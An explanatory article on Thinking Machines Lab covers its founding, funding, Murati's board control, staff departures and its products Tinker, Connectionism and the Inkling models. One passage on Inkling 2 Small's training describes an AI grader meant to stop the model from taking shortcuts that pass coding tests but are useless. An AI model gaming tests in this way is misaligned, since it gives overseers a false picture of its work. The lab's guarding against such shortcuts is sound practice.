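# The Leadership of Thinking Machines Lab since 2025

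## How the lab was founded, funded and controlled

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched it in February 2025 and is its chief executive. It sells a service called Tinker that customers use to adapt existing AI models, and since July 2026 it has also released its own models under the name Inkling. It raised about $2 billion before it had anything to sell, on terms that reportedly gave Murati the final say over almost every decision.

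An AI model of the ChatGPT kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. Its developer sets them by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data to suit the model to a particular task or user. Most of the best-known companies keep their weights private and rent out access, but anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) explained that an organisation can fine-tune such a model on its own confidential data and run it on machines it controls, which gives it more choice over hosting and cost than most closed models do.

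### The founders and the launch

Murati was born in Albania and trained as an engineer. She worked at Tesla and at Leap Motion, a maker of hand-tracking devices, before joining OpenAI in 2018. She became its chief technology officer in May 2022. In November 2023 OpenAI's board replaced the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Murati. She held the post for three days, and Altman returned soon afterwards. She left OpenAI in September 2024.

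John Schulman, the new lab's chief scientist, co-founded OpenAI and was central to developing ChatGPT. He left in August 2024 for Anthropic, a rival started by other former OpenAI staff, and stayed about six months. According to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup*, he announced his exit from Anthropic in the same month that Murati unveiled her company. Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice president of research who left in the same month as Murati, became chief technology officer.

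About 30 people worked at the lab when it publicly announced its name. eWeek listed recruits from Google, Meta, Mistral and Character AI, as well as OpenAI. Murati gave no date for a first product and no details of funding. In its founding statement, the lab proposed to build AI systems that work with people and that people can adapt to their own needs and values. Axios observed that other companies led by OpenAI alumni, including Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, had focused more single-mindedly on AI more powerful than humans. Thinking Machines Lab also committed to building models "at the frontier of capabilities". It complained that knowledge of how the most advanced models are trained was confined to a few labs, promised to publish papers and code often, and made some commitments on safety.

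The investment firm Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines* page lists six co-founders: Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. The "founding team" is the larger group of first employees, but press counts of departures often combine the two groups. At least three of the six co-founders have since gone to Meta or OpenAI.

### A $2 billion seed round

A seed round is a start-up's first sizeable sale of shares to outside investors. It usually raises a modest sum, before the company has much to show. Garfinkle (2025) wrote about Murati's plans in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, for Fortune's venture capital newsletter. The other deals in that day's issue included seed rounds of $12 million and $6 million.

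Murati sought $2 billion in seed funding. Fortune (2025), following a Business Insider report that April, reported that this could be the largest seed round in the history of the technology industry. The nearest comparison was Safe Superintelligence's seed round, which had raised $1 billion. Murati's round stood out for its size at such an early stage rather than for the company's valuation, since Safe Superintelligence had by then reportedly reached a valuation of $30 billion.

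By 23 June the lab had raised most of the money. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, put the total at close to $2 billion and said the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, with Accel and Conviction Partners taking part. Murati confirmed the round in July. Malik's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's AI Startup Raises $2B Seed Funding Round* lists the other backers as Nvidia, ServiceNow, Cisco, Advanced Micro Devices and the trading firm Jane Street, and cites Reuters for a valuation of $12 billion.

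The two reported valuations, $10 billion and $12 billion, describe the same deal. The first is what investors agreed the company was worth before their investment (the pre-money valuation), and the second includes the $2 billion they put in (the post-money valuation). On those figures, the seed investors together bought about a sixth of the company.

Albania, where Murati was born, was one of the smaller backers. An earlier version of *Thinking Machines*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that tracks private companies, reports that the country's sovereign wealth fund committed $10 million. It dates the round to January 2025, before the lab had launched, so its details may be unreliable. The updated version corrects the date to July and names the Albanian government as the investor. At a $12 billion valuation, $10 million buys less than 0.1% of the company, so the stake matters little financially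 to either side.

### Who holds the votes

Founders of sought-after start-ups commonly hold shares with extra votes, but Murati's terms went further. The Information first reported in spring 2025 that, according to documents potential investors had received, her board vote had "the same weight as all the other board directors' votes plus one".

The formula gives Murati one more vote than all the other directors combined, however many seats later investors obtain. If four other directors have one vote each, she has five and wins even when all of them oppose her. If three more directors join, she has eight votes against their seven.

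In a follow-up, Palazzolo at The Information wrote that the arrangement gave Murati a full veto over matters such as accepting an offer for the company, firing executives and setting their pay. If anything, "veto" understates her power, because a majority of votes can pass motions as well as block them. Garfinkle concluded that Murati could make board decisions alone. Lawyers told The Information that they knew of no precedent for this degree of control.

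Owners exercise power through shareholder votes as well as through the board. Shareholders elect directors and usually have to approve the largest transactions, such as a merger. Here too the founding team would have an advantage, because its shares would carry 100 times the votes of ordinary ones, according to Garfinkle, who cites The Information's reporting. If these shares made up 10% of the stock, then for every 100 shares the founding team would have 1,000 votes and everyone else 90, giving it about 92% of the total. It would need only about 1% of the stock to outvote all other shareholders combined.

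The 10% figure is an illustration. The supervoting shares belong to the founding team as a group, not to Murati alone, so how many of those votes she can count on depends on how the shares are divided and what happens to the shares of people who leave. Her vote on the board does not depend on either.

The reports date from around the start of May 2025, about two months before Murati announced the round, and they describe the terms then on offer, which may differ from the final ones. But the board formula comes from documents, not just from someone's recollection, so it is better evidence than most of what the press has reported about the lab's finances. Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply.

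Investors disagreed about whether the extra votes were wise. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had just seen a similar clause in a defence start-up's fundraising, called them a governance innovation and explained their purpose to Garfinkle. New investors tend to ask for a board seat each time a company raises money, until they outnumber the founders and independent directors and control the company. The extra votes prevent this. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained why an investor might accept such terms. Venture investors usually hold a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything in a sale. Butler thought a company such as Microsoft would pay a billion or two for the team alone, so investors seemed likely to recover their money and had a chance to own part of the next Google.

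Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a board exists to check major decisions, such as when to sell the company, and that this one could not do so. His example also shows a weakness in Butler's reasoning, because a right to be paid first in a sale is worth little without a sale, and Murati has the deciding vote on whether to accept an offer. Meta reportedly made an approach in 2025. The team's value also supports a minimum price only if the team stays. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings was less concerned, saying that the founder is in charge of many young companies anyway and the paperwork merely records it.

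The lab's legal form does not change this balance much. Murati set it up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This lets directors turn down the most profitable course. But it does not add an outside body to judge how well they weigh the two, and where one director can outvote the rest, she largely decides how to weigh them.

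### Money and computing power since 2025

Four months after the seed round, the lab was seeking more money. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion* relayed a Bloomberg report of 13 November 2025 on early talks at a valuation of $50 billion, $55 billion or $60 billion. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars in new funding*, citing The Information, put the amount sought at up to $5 billion. In January 2026, with the talks under way, Zoph and two other researchers left on a single day, and The Information treated their departures as a test of investors' willingness to accept the $50 billion valuation. The talks later broke off without a deal. Given the timing, the departures may have been the cause, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

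The lab next completed an agreement with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips and a shareholder since the seed round. On 10 March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had made a "significant investment" and that the lab would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems over several years. Systems on that scale draw roughly as much electricity as one large nuclear reactor produces. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) described a gigawatt as a threshold that only the largest AI laboratories had approached, and the deal as a sign that Murati meant to compete with them directly instead of building tools on top of other companies' models. The lab had by then grown from about 30 employees to about 120, according to Axios' source close to the company.

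Nvidia and Thinking Machines presented the investment as done, although they would not disclose its size. The gigawatt of computing power was still a commitment, with the first systems due in early 2027. The agreement also covers joint work on training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips, and a promise to widen access to open models for companies and researchers.

Reports of fundraising talks resurfaced in September. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first put the sum at $1 billion or more, at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel likely to lead. Many outlets repeated the $1 billion figure. Dina (2026) noted in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that The Information had since revised the target to $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia to supply about half. The new detail came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had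 briefed the investors in its own funds. The firm is well placed to know, but it also owns a large block of the lab's shares and so has an interest in a high valuation.

The $40 billion valuation was four times the 2025 pre-money figure but below what Murati had sought a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* also repeated a figure from the same reporting for annualised revenue, at least a few hundred million dollars. If revenue was $400 million, the valuation would be a hundred times revenue.

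Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian news report that relayed Business Insider, said on 9 November 2026 that the round was close to completion, with Accel leading a $5 billion investment at a valuation of $40 billion before the investment and $45 billion after it. By early December neither the company nor its investors appear to have announced a closing, and Sacra's profile on 1 December still listed $2 billion raised at a $12 billion valuation. The profile is weak evidence on its own, since its total also seems to omit Nvidia's investment in March. The $40 billion valuation is still best described as under negotiation.

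If the round closes on those terms, Nvidia would gain about 6% of the company on top of its existing stakes, while also selling the lab its most important equipment. Part of its investment could well come back to it as payment for chips. New investors would own about 11% of the stock, so a founding team that held 10% before the deal would hold just under 9% after it. With 100 votes a share, the team's portion of the vote would fall only from about 92% to about 91%. Because dilution cannot loosen this control at any realistic pace, new investors would have to bargain for different terms, which Garfinkle expected them to do if the company's performance was mediocre.

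## Who left the lab and who took over

Four of the six co-founders left between October 2025 and July 2026. Murati's extra votes let her turn down any buyer for the company, but they don't let her stop employees from leaving.

### Meta's approach and Tulloch's exit

Meta first tried to buy the whole lab. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly offered about $1 billion and Murati refused. Other outlets also report the refusal, but the price is doubtful because, once the $2 billion seed round had closed, a $1 billion bid would have been less than the cash the lab held. Either Zuckerberg made the offer before then or the figure is wrong.

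Contrary Research's profile of the company, *Thinking Machines Lab*, says that in August 2025 Meta approached more than a dozen of the lab's researchers with very large offers, and that all of them at first said no, unlike researchers at other labs where Meta was recruiting. Andrew Tulloch later changed his mind. He told colleagues on Friday 10 October that he was leaving for Meta, and the lab confirmed it the next day. Hagey and Bobrowsky (2025), in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta*, quoted a spokeswoman as saying he had left "for personal reasons". Tulloch had previously worked at Meta for 11 years, before a stint at OpenAI.

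The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch up to $1.5 billion over six years. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* breaks this down into salary, bonuses and stock incentives. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* noted that Meta had earlier called the figure "ridiculous". The figure refers to the offer Tulloch turned down in the summer. Nobody has published the terms he accepted in October, though later articles often treat them as the same as the summer offer.

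### The break with Zoph

On 14 January 2026, Murati wrote on X that the lab had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer, and that Soumith Chintala would replace him. Within the hour, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph. It had also hired Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team.

The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, citing The Information, reported that Murati had just announced Zoph's dismissal and was still speaking at an all-hands meeting when Metz and Schoenholz surprised her by quitting by Slack message. Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, left the next day. Guy went to OpenAI.

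The lab gave no public reason for dismissing Zoph, so its explanation is known only from reports of what Murati told employees. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites the technology publication Core Memory, which reported that she gave the reason as "unethical conduct". The Information reported that she cited poor performance and talking to competitors.

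Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes a post in which Simo wrote that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". Bloomberg also reported a memo to OpenAI staff in which she wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo wrote of the allegation of unethical conduct, "We do not share these concerns."

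These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, Murati dismissed Zoph, and Simo's "several weeks" fits the claim that Zoph had been talking to a competitor. It doesn't prove that claim, because Simo did not say which of the three OpenAI had been dealing with in those weeks. Senior researchers also commonly discuss a new job before they resign, and that alone would not normally count as misconduct.

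The two sides disagree about why Murati fired Zoph when she did. If Simo is right about Monday's conversation, Murati already knew that Zoph might leave, and that could have prompted the dismissal. But she could also have had other grounds by then. Neither side has published evidence that would settle this, and nobody has shown that Zoph behaved unethically or that Murati used the allegation as a pretext. The lab appears never to have said publicly what the alleged conduct was. Simo did not say whether OpenAI had looked into the allegation, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in defending someone it had just hired. Kahn and Goldman got no on-the-record response from Zoph, OpenAI or the lab.

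The Verge reported that Zoph left OpenAI in June 2026, about five months after rejoining. In August Google announced that it had hired him as a vice president of research. *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力 Gemini 研发* (杨, 2026), a Chinese technology news report, quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that Zoph would bring his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini, Google's family of models.

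### Chintala as chief technology officer

Soumith Chintala co-created PyTorch, the free software library that many AI researchers use to build and train models. PyTorch began at Meta, where he worked for 11 years. He was already at Thinking Machines Lab by January, so the lab could name him CTO on the day it dismissed Zoph. Murati called him "a major contributor to our team" in the announcement, which is reproduced in Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*.

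Zoph specialised in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training in which developers shape how it behaves. They often do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Chintala is best known for his work on tools that other people use to train models, and Tinker is such a tool. He also had long experience of running an open-source project, which suited a company that had promised to share its code. John Schulman, who researches reinforcement learning, was still at the lab and could cover much of Zoph's work.

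The appointment seems to have worked, at least in that the lab kept releasing products. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) credits the team under Chintala with both launches that followed Zoph's exit. It is hard to tell how much of that is Chintala's doing, since the lab was already planning in January to release its own models and a voice assistant that year.

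### Counting the losses and the hires

Meta continued to recruit from the lab, and in March 2026 it hired Joshua Gross, the founding engineer who had built Tinker. Gross now leads engineering teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Meta created in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang, former chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Devendra Chaplot also left in March 2026, to join Elon Musk's xAI. By 21 April, The Next Web counted nine members of the founding team who had left, five for Meta, three for OpenAI and one for xAI.

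Business Insider reported that Meta had hired five members of the founding team, then raised the figure to seven in another report that April. The second figure is best read as an update, not a rival estimate. Tulloch was the only co-founder Meta had hired by then. With seven at Meta, the founding team's losses total eleven.

The Next Web also wrote that Murati had lost most of the team the company was built around. That is true only if the team is defined narrowly, because about 30 people worked at the lab when it launched, and eleven is a little over a third of them.

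The lab was meanwhile hiring much faster than it lost people. Its staff has since grown from 30 to about 130 despite about a dozen departures, so it must have recruited more than 100 people. TechCrunch traced some of them to Meta, so people moved in both directions between the two companies. Neal Wu, a champion competitive programmer who had worked at the coding start-up Cognition, also joined, as did the team of Workshop Labs, a start-up focused on how people keep their economic power as AI advances. Headcount is a poor measure of what the lab lost, though, because new recruits do not automatically replace the judgment and reputation of its founders.

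In November 2026, Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, on the Russian business site rb.ru, that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. No company statement or earlier report with that figure has been found. A third of a staff of 130 would be more than 40 people, over three times as many departures as the press has documented. The figure fits the founding team far better, since the nine people counted in April and Lilian Weng, who left in July, make ten out of about 30. Most likely, outlets repeating a figure for the first employees turned it into one for the whole company, but that is an inference, and the claim about the whole staff has no known support.

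Even losing one in three people would not be extraordinary in this industry. The Next Web reports researcher retention rates of 67% at OpenAI and 78% at Google DeepMind, but it does not state the period, so the comparison is rough. The departures from Thinking Machines Lab are unusual because the people who left were so senior.

### Why they left

Two days after Zoph left, Kahn and Goldman set out most of the explanations now in circulation. Their main source is an unnamed former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with people at the lab.

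Pay is the explanation for the departures with the most evidence. The former researcher said that they "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to those who returned. A young company can offer shares that might be worth billions, but it can't match the cash of Meta or Google. Its shares are also harder to sell. Kahn and Goldman point out that Google and Meta let some researchers turn stock into cash within months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking about going public.

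Yet more than a dozen researchers turned Meta down in August 2025, when the offers were at their most notorious, so money alone was not enough. Money also did not keep people at their next employers. Metz left OpenAI after about seven months, and MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported his move to Meta in August. Tulloch resigned from Meta in September, less than a year into a reportedly six-year package, and, according to Calcalist, gave no reason. Researchers in such demand can move whenever another job looks better, for reasons other than pay alone.

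There is less evidence that people left for more computing power. Large labs buy so many chips that Nvidia gives them priority, and a small lab may struggle to get enough for its research. Kahn and Goldman offer this as a possible reason but name nobody who left because of it. But they also say that a lab with few customers can devote most of its chips to research, while OpenAI has to serve ChatGPT's users. People kept leaving after the lab announced its large Nvidia deal in March 2026, but that proves little, because the first systems were not due until early 2027.

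The former researcher described frustration among some staff over "the lack of clarity on where the product direction was going", but added that the lab had recently resolved the problem. Kahn and Goldman saw a further hint of this frustration in the reporting lines at OpenAI. Zoph was to report to Simo, who ran products, Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph, and none of them was to work for the head of research. Frustration over product direction may partly explain the January departures, but it does not explain the departure of Gross, who had built a product that customers were already using, or Weng, who left in the same month that the lab released Inkling.

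The former researcher also suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage the lab's fundraising by hiring its best-known people. The timing fits this account. The exits came during the $50 billion funding talks, and The Information found some of Murati's investors "rattled". The Next Web treats the departures as one reason the talks failed. But the harm isn't evidence that anyone intended it, and OpenAI had an ordinary motive for rehiring three researchers it already knew. According to The Decoder, Murati had herself left OpenAI during an important fundraising phase in late 2024 and taken 20 colleagues with her. A wish to disrupt the lab could also explain only why OpenAI made the offers, not why the researchers accepted them.

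*Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that, in a public message in July 2026, Weng attributed her departure to her health and the unending demands of a founder's job. This reason is not on Kahn and Goldman's list. Two days later, OpenAI rehired her to lead research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help improve their own training and their successors. Ramesh describes the new job as specialised, with clearer limits than a founder's, which is consistent with the reason Weng gave. Her first-hand account is better evidence than anything available for the other three co-founders. It also suggests that the pace of work at the lab belongs among the explanations for the departures, though it cannot show how many others had the same experience.

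### Where the six co-founders are now

Counts of the remaining founders have often been wrong. Neowin wrote in January that Schulman was the only key founder left besides Murati, but this has been true only since Weng left in July.

| Co-founder | Role at the lab | Left | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive | Still there | Chief executive |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist | Still there | Chief scientist (The Next Web, September 2026) |
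| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | July 2026 | Leads research on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI (Ramesh, July 2026) |
| Barret Zoph | Chief technology officer | January 2026 | Vice president of research at Google (杨, August 2026) |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | January 2026 | Meta Superintelligence Labs (MediaPost, August 2026) |
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | October 2025 | Resigned from Meta, no new employer named (Calcalist, September 2026) |

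## What the lab has built and published

Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025, ten days before it confirmed that Andrew Tulloch had left. It has since previewed a model for live conversation and released the Inkling family. Its research blog, Connectionism, started shortly before Tinker's release and explains some of the engineering behind Tinker.

### Tinker

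Fine-tuning a large model normally takes many GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI, and engineers who can keep them working together. With Tinker, the customer writes an ordinary Python program, which can run on a laptop, and the lab's machines do the heavy computation. Crouse (2025) reported in *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* that Tinker opened as a free private beta, with usage charges to follow within weeks.

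According to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, the customer supplies the training data, the loop that repeats the training, and a loss function, which is a formula measuring how far the model's output is from what the customer wants. The loop uses a handful of commands:

1. `forward_backward` sends a batch of examples to the lab's machines. They run the model on the examples, compute the loss and work out the gradients, which show how a small change in each trainable weight would change the loss.
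2. `optim_step` uses the gradients to adjust those weights slightly.
3. `sample` generates text from the current version of the model. The customer can read the samples to check progress or, in reinforcement learning, score them and train on the scores.
4. `save_state` stores the result, and `load_state` picks up the training again later.

A typical program repeats the first two steps many times. Customers can switch base models by changing one piece of text in the code. They can also download the weights they have trained and run them with another company.

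Tinker does not retrain the whole model. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 262,144 weights, about 1.6% as many as W. Their product is also 4,096 by 4,096, so it can change every weight in W, but not all of them independently. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more weights. The short example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook*, a collection of sample code, uses rank 32.

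LoRA also makes the service cheaper to run because the original weights never change, so many customers can share one copy of the base model, each with their own small B and A. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists Tinker's price for training that model as $1.50 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), or $3.00 with very long inputs.

Mantic, a forecasting company, described its use of Tinker in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post on the lab's site. It used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The model earned more reward for putting more probability on what happened. Mantic then tested it on questions from a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. On the tournament's scale, answering 50% to every question scores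 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in Mantic's comparison. Always answering 18.8%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so training increased the model's lead over this baseline by more than 40%. Because the fine-tuned model made different mistakes from the others, it was also one of the two most useful models in a combined forecast.

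Mantic is a satisfied customer writing on Thinking Machines' website, and the general models have improved since. The result still shows that Tinker can be useful to a company like Mantic, which had thousands of questions with known answers and a clear way to score them. A company without either would have much less to gain.

### Connectionism

The lab promised at its launch to publish often, and it posts technical work on its blog, Connectionism. The first post, in September 2025, was Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which explains why a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

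Some variation is deliberate, because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. If developers set the "temperature" to zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so its answers should be identical. But when He asked an open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, he got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

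The usual explanation was rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and GPUs do many additions at once. He showed that this explanation was incomplete, since a GPU that repeats the same calculation generally gets exactly the same result. The usual account left out that servers process requests in batches, and that the software changes the order of its additions to suit the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

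To fix this, Horace He rewrote three basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, though the change doesn't make answers more accurate. It also slows the model down. In a test on a smaller model, the run took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Repeatability matters most for reinforcement learning. One program generates a model's answers and another trains the model on them. If the two programs round numbers differently, the model is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model. In He's experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. Training stayed stable when the two programs matched exactly, though a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

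Later that month, the team behind SGLang, a free program for running models, built on the lab's code to make the method faster. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the team reported an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 62% in He's test.

John Schulman, the lab's chief scientist, wrote *LoRA Without Regret*, which came out two days before Tinker. He and his colleagues tested when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data, at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and compared how fast the loss fell.

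On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank performed as well as full fine-tuning. Low ranks did worse once the data contained more information than the added weights could store. LoRA also did worse with very large batches, and it worked poorly when the team applied it only to the model's attention layers, as many people did at the time. It needed a learning rate, the size of each adjustment, about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so someone who reused the settings from full fine-tuning could easily have concluded that LoRA was the worse method.

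In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Schulman explained this by counting information. If the only feedback on an attempt is whether the answer was right, each attempt provides at most about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 addition to a model of eight billion weights has about three million weights, which is more than enough to store them.

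The lab had a commercial reason to like this conclusion, because Tinker offered only LoRA. Tinker's documentation relies on the post when it says that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for "many important use cases", and it lists full fine-tuning as an expected addition. However, later work supports the part about reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen model to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems by training just 13 numbers. With supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, they needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Thirteen numbers can hardly hold much new mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn out ability the model already had. A customer who wants to teach a model a large body of new facts should not expect so few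 to be enough.

### Interaction models

In May 2026 the lab previewed what it calls an interaction model, which is trained to handle live speech, video and text natively. An ordinary voice assistant waits for the speaker to stop before it replies, and it takes in little or nothing while it talks. It has to infer from a pause whether the person has finished, and it can't comment on something in a video as it happens.

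PixelMind AI's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Unveils TML-Interaction-Small*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, explains that the lab's model divides a conversation into 200-millisecond slices. In each slice, the model takes in new sound and images and can produce output, so it can listen, watch and speak at once. The user and the model can therefore interrupt each other, and the model has to choose in each slice whether to stay silent.

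The model has 276 billion weights. PixelMind AI reported in a headline that it beats OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, apparently in a test of latency, the delay before a reply. A short delay matters a great deal in speech, but a latency test doesn't measure the quality of the reply. The lab released the model as a research preview, so its everyday usefulness is still largely untested.

### Inkling

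The lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch for general use, on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion, or about 4%, for each token. This design, called Mixture-of-Experts, means the model needs much less computation to run than its total size suggests, though all the weights still have to fit in memory. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Users can set how long it reasons before it answers.

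The lab released the weights under an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It wrote that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customisation. As a demonstration, the lab had Inkling write and run a Tinker job that retrained Inkling never to use the letter "e".

The lab trained Inkling's weights from scratch, but Axios reported that the final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, a Chinese competitor.

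Outside reviewers mostly agreed with the lab's description. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open-weight models and welcomed another American one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, described small operations added to every layer that mix information between neighbouring tokens, an unusual design. He could not tell how much they help because the lab did not publish a comparison without them.

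Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that independently tests AI models, found that Inkling was weak on factual questions. The model answered 40% correctly and about 38% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was 63%, meaning that when it did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 63% of the time instead of, for example, declining to answer.

Inkling-Small followed two weeks later, with 276 billion weights, 12 billion of them active. Artificial Analysis scored it at 40 on its overall index, against 41 for the full model (*Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling*, 2026). Nearly matching a model more than three times larger in two weeks is good progress, but it also suggests that Inkling gained rather little from its size.

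### Inkling 2 Small and its rivals

The second generation began on 5 November 2026 with Inkling 2 Small. It has 594 billion weights, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small, and 17 billion of them are active. It takes text and images but, unlike Inkling, not audio.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the improvement to more efficient initial training and one large run of reinforcement learning, which included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. In many of these tasks, an AI grader judged the model's approach to the problem as well as whether its code passed the tests. Such a grader is meant to discourage shortcuts that pass the tests but would be useless in practice. The lab also tested early versions with programmers through the coding tool OpenCode, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

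Artificial Analysis made its index much harder in October, so the July scores of 40 and 41 no longer apply. On the new version, Inkling 2 Small scores 31, far above Inkling at 12 and Inkling-Small at 13. The table compares Inkling 2 Small with leading open-weight rivals on this index, which covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and on AutomationBench-AA, a test of carrying out tasks in business software.

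| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | AutomationBench-AA (independent scores listed by Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | 62% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 31 | 46% |
| Ergo | Amazon | – | 70% |

On the index, Inkling 2 Small is one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, while Kimi is far ahead of all three. The best closed model scored 58 in October. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the lab released the weights. Any such lead was short, because Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and two days later Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models on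 a related index.

The gap between the two American models, Ergo and Inkling 2 Small, depends on the task. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports a ranking based on millions of user sessions, in which Ergo leads by only four points on agent tasks and Inkling 2 Small leads in general chat. Ergo uses 55 billion active weights, more than three times as many as Inkling 2 Small, so nearly matching it would be a good result for the smaller model. But on AutomationBench-AA, Inkling 2 Small trails Ergo by 24 points.

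Scores also vary with who runs the test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets research tasks in a command-line environment, the lab reports a score of 5.7% for Inkling 2 Small, while Amazon (2026) measured 2.9% when introducing Ergo. Each company was promoting its own model, and differences in set-up can easily produce a gap of that size. Both figures are low compared with Kimi's score of more than 30%.

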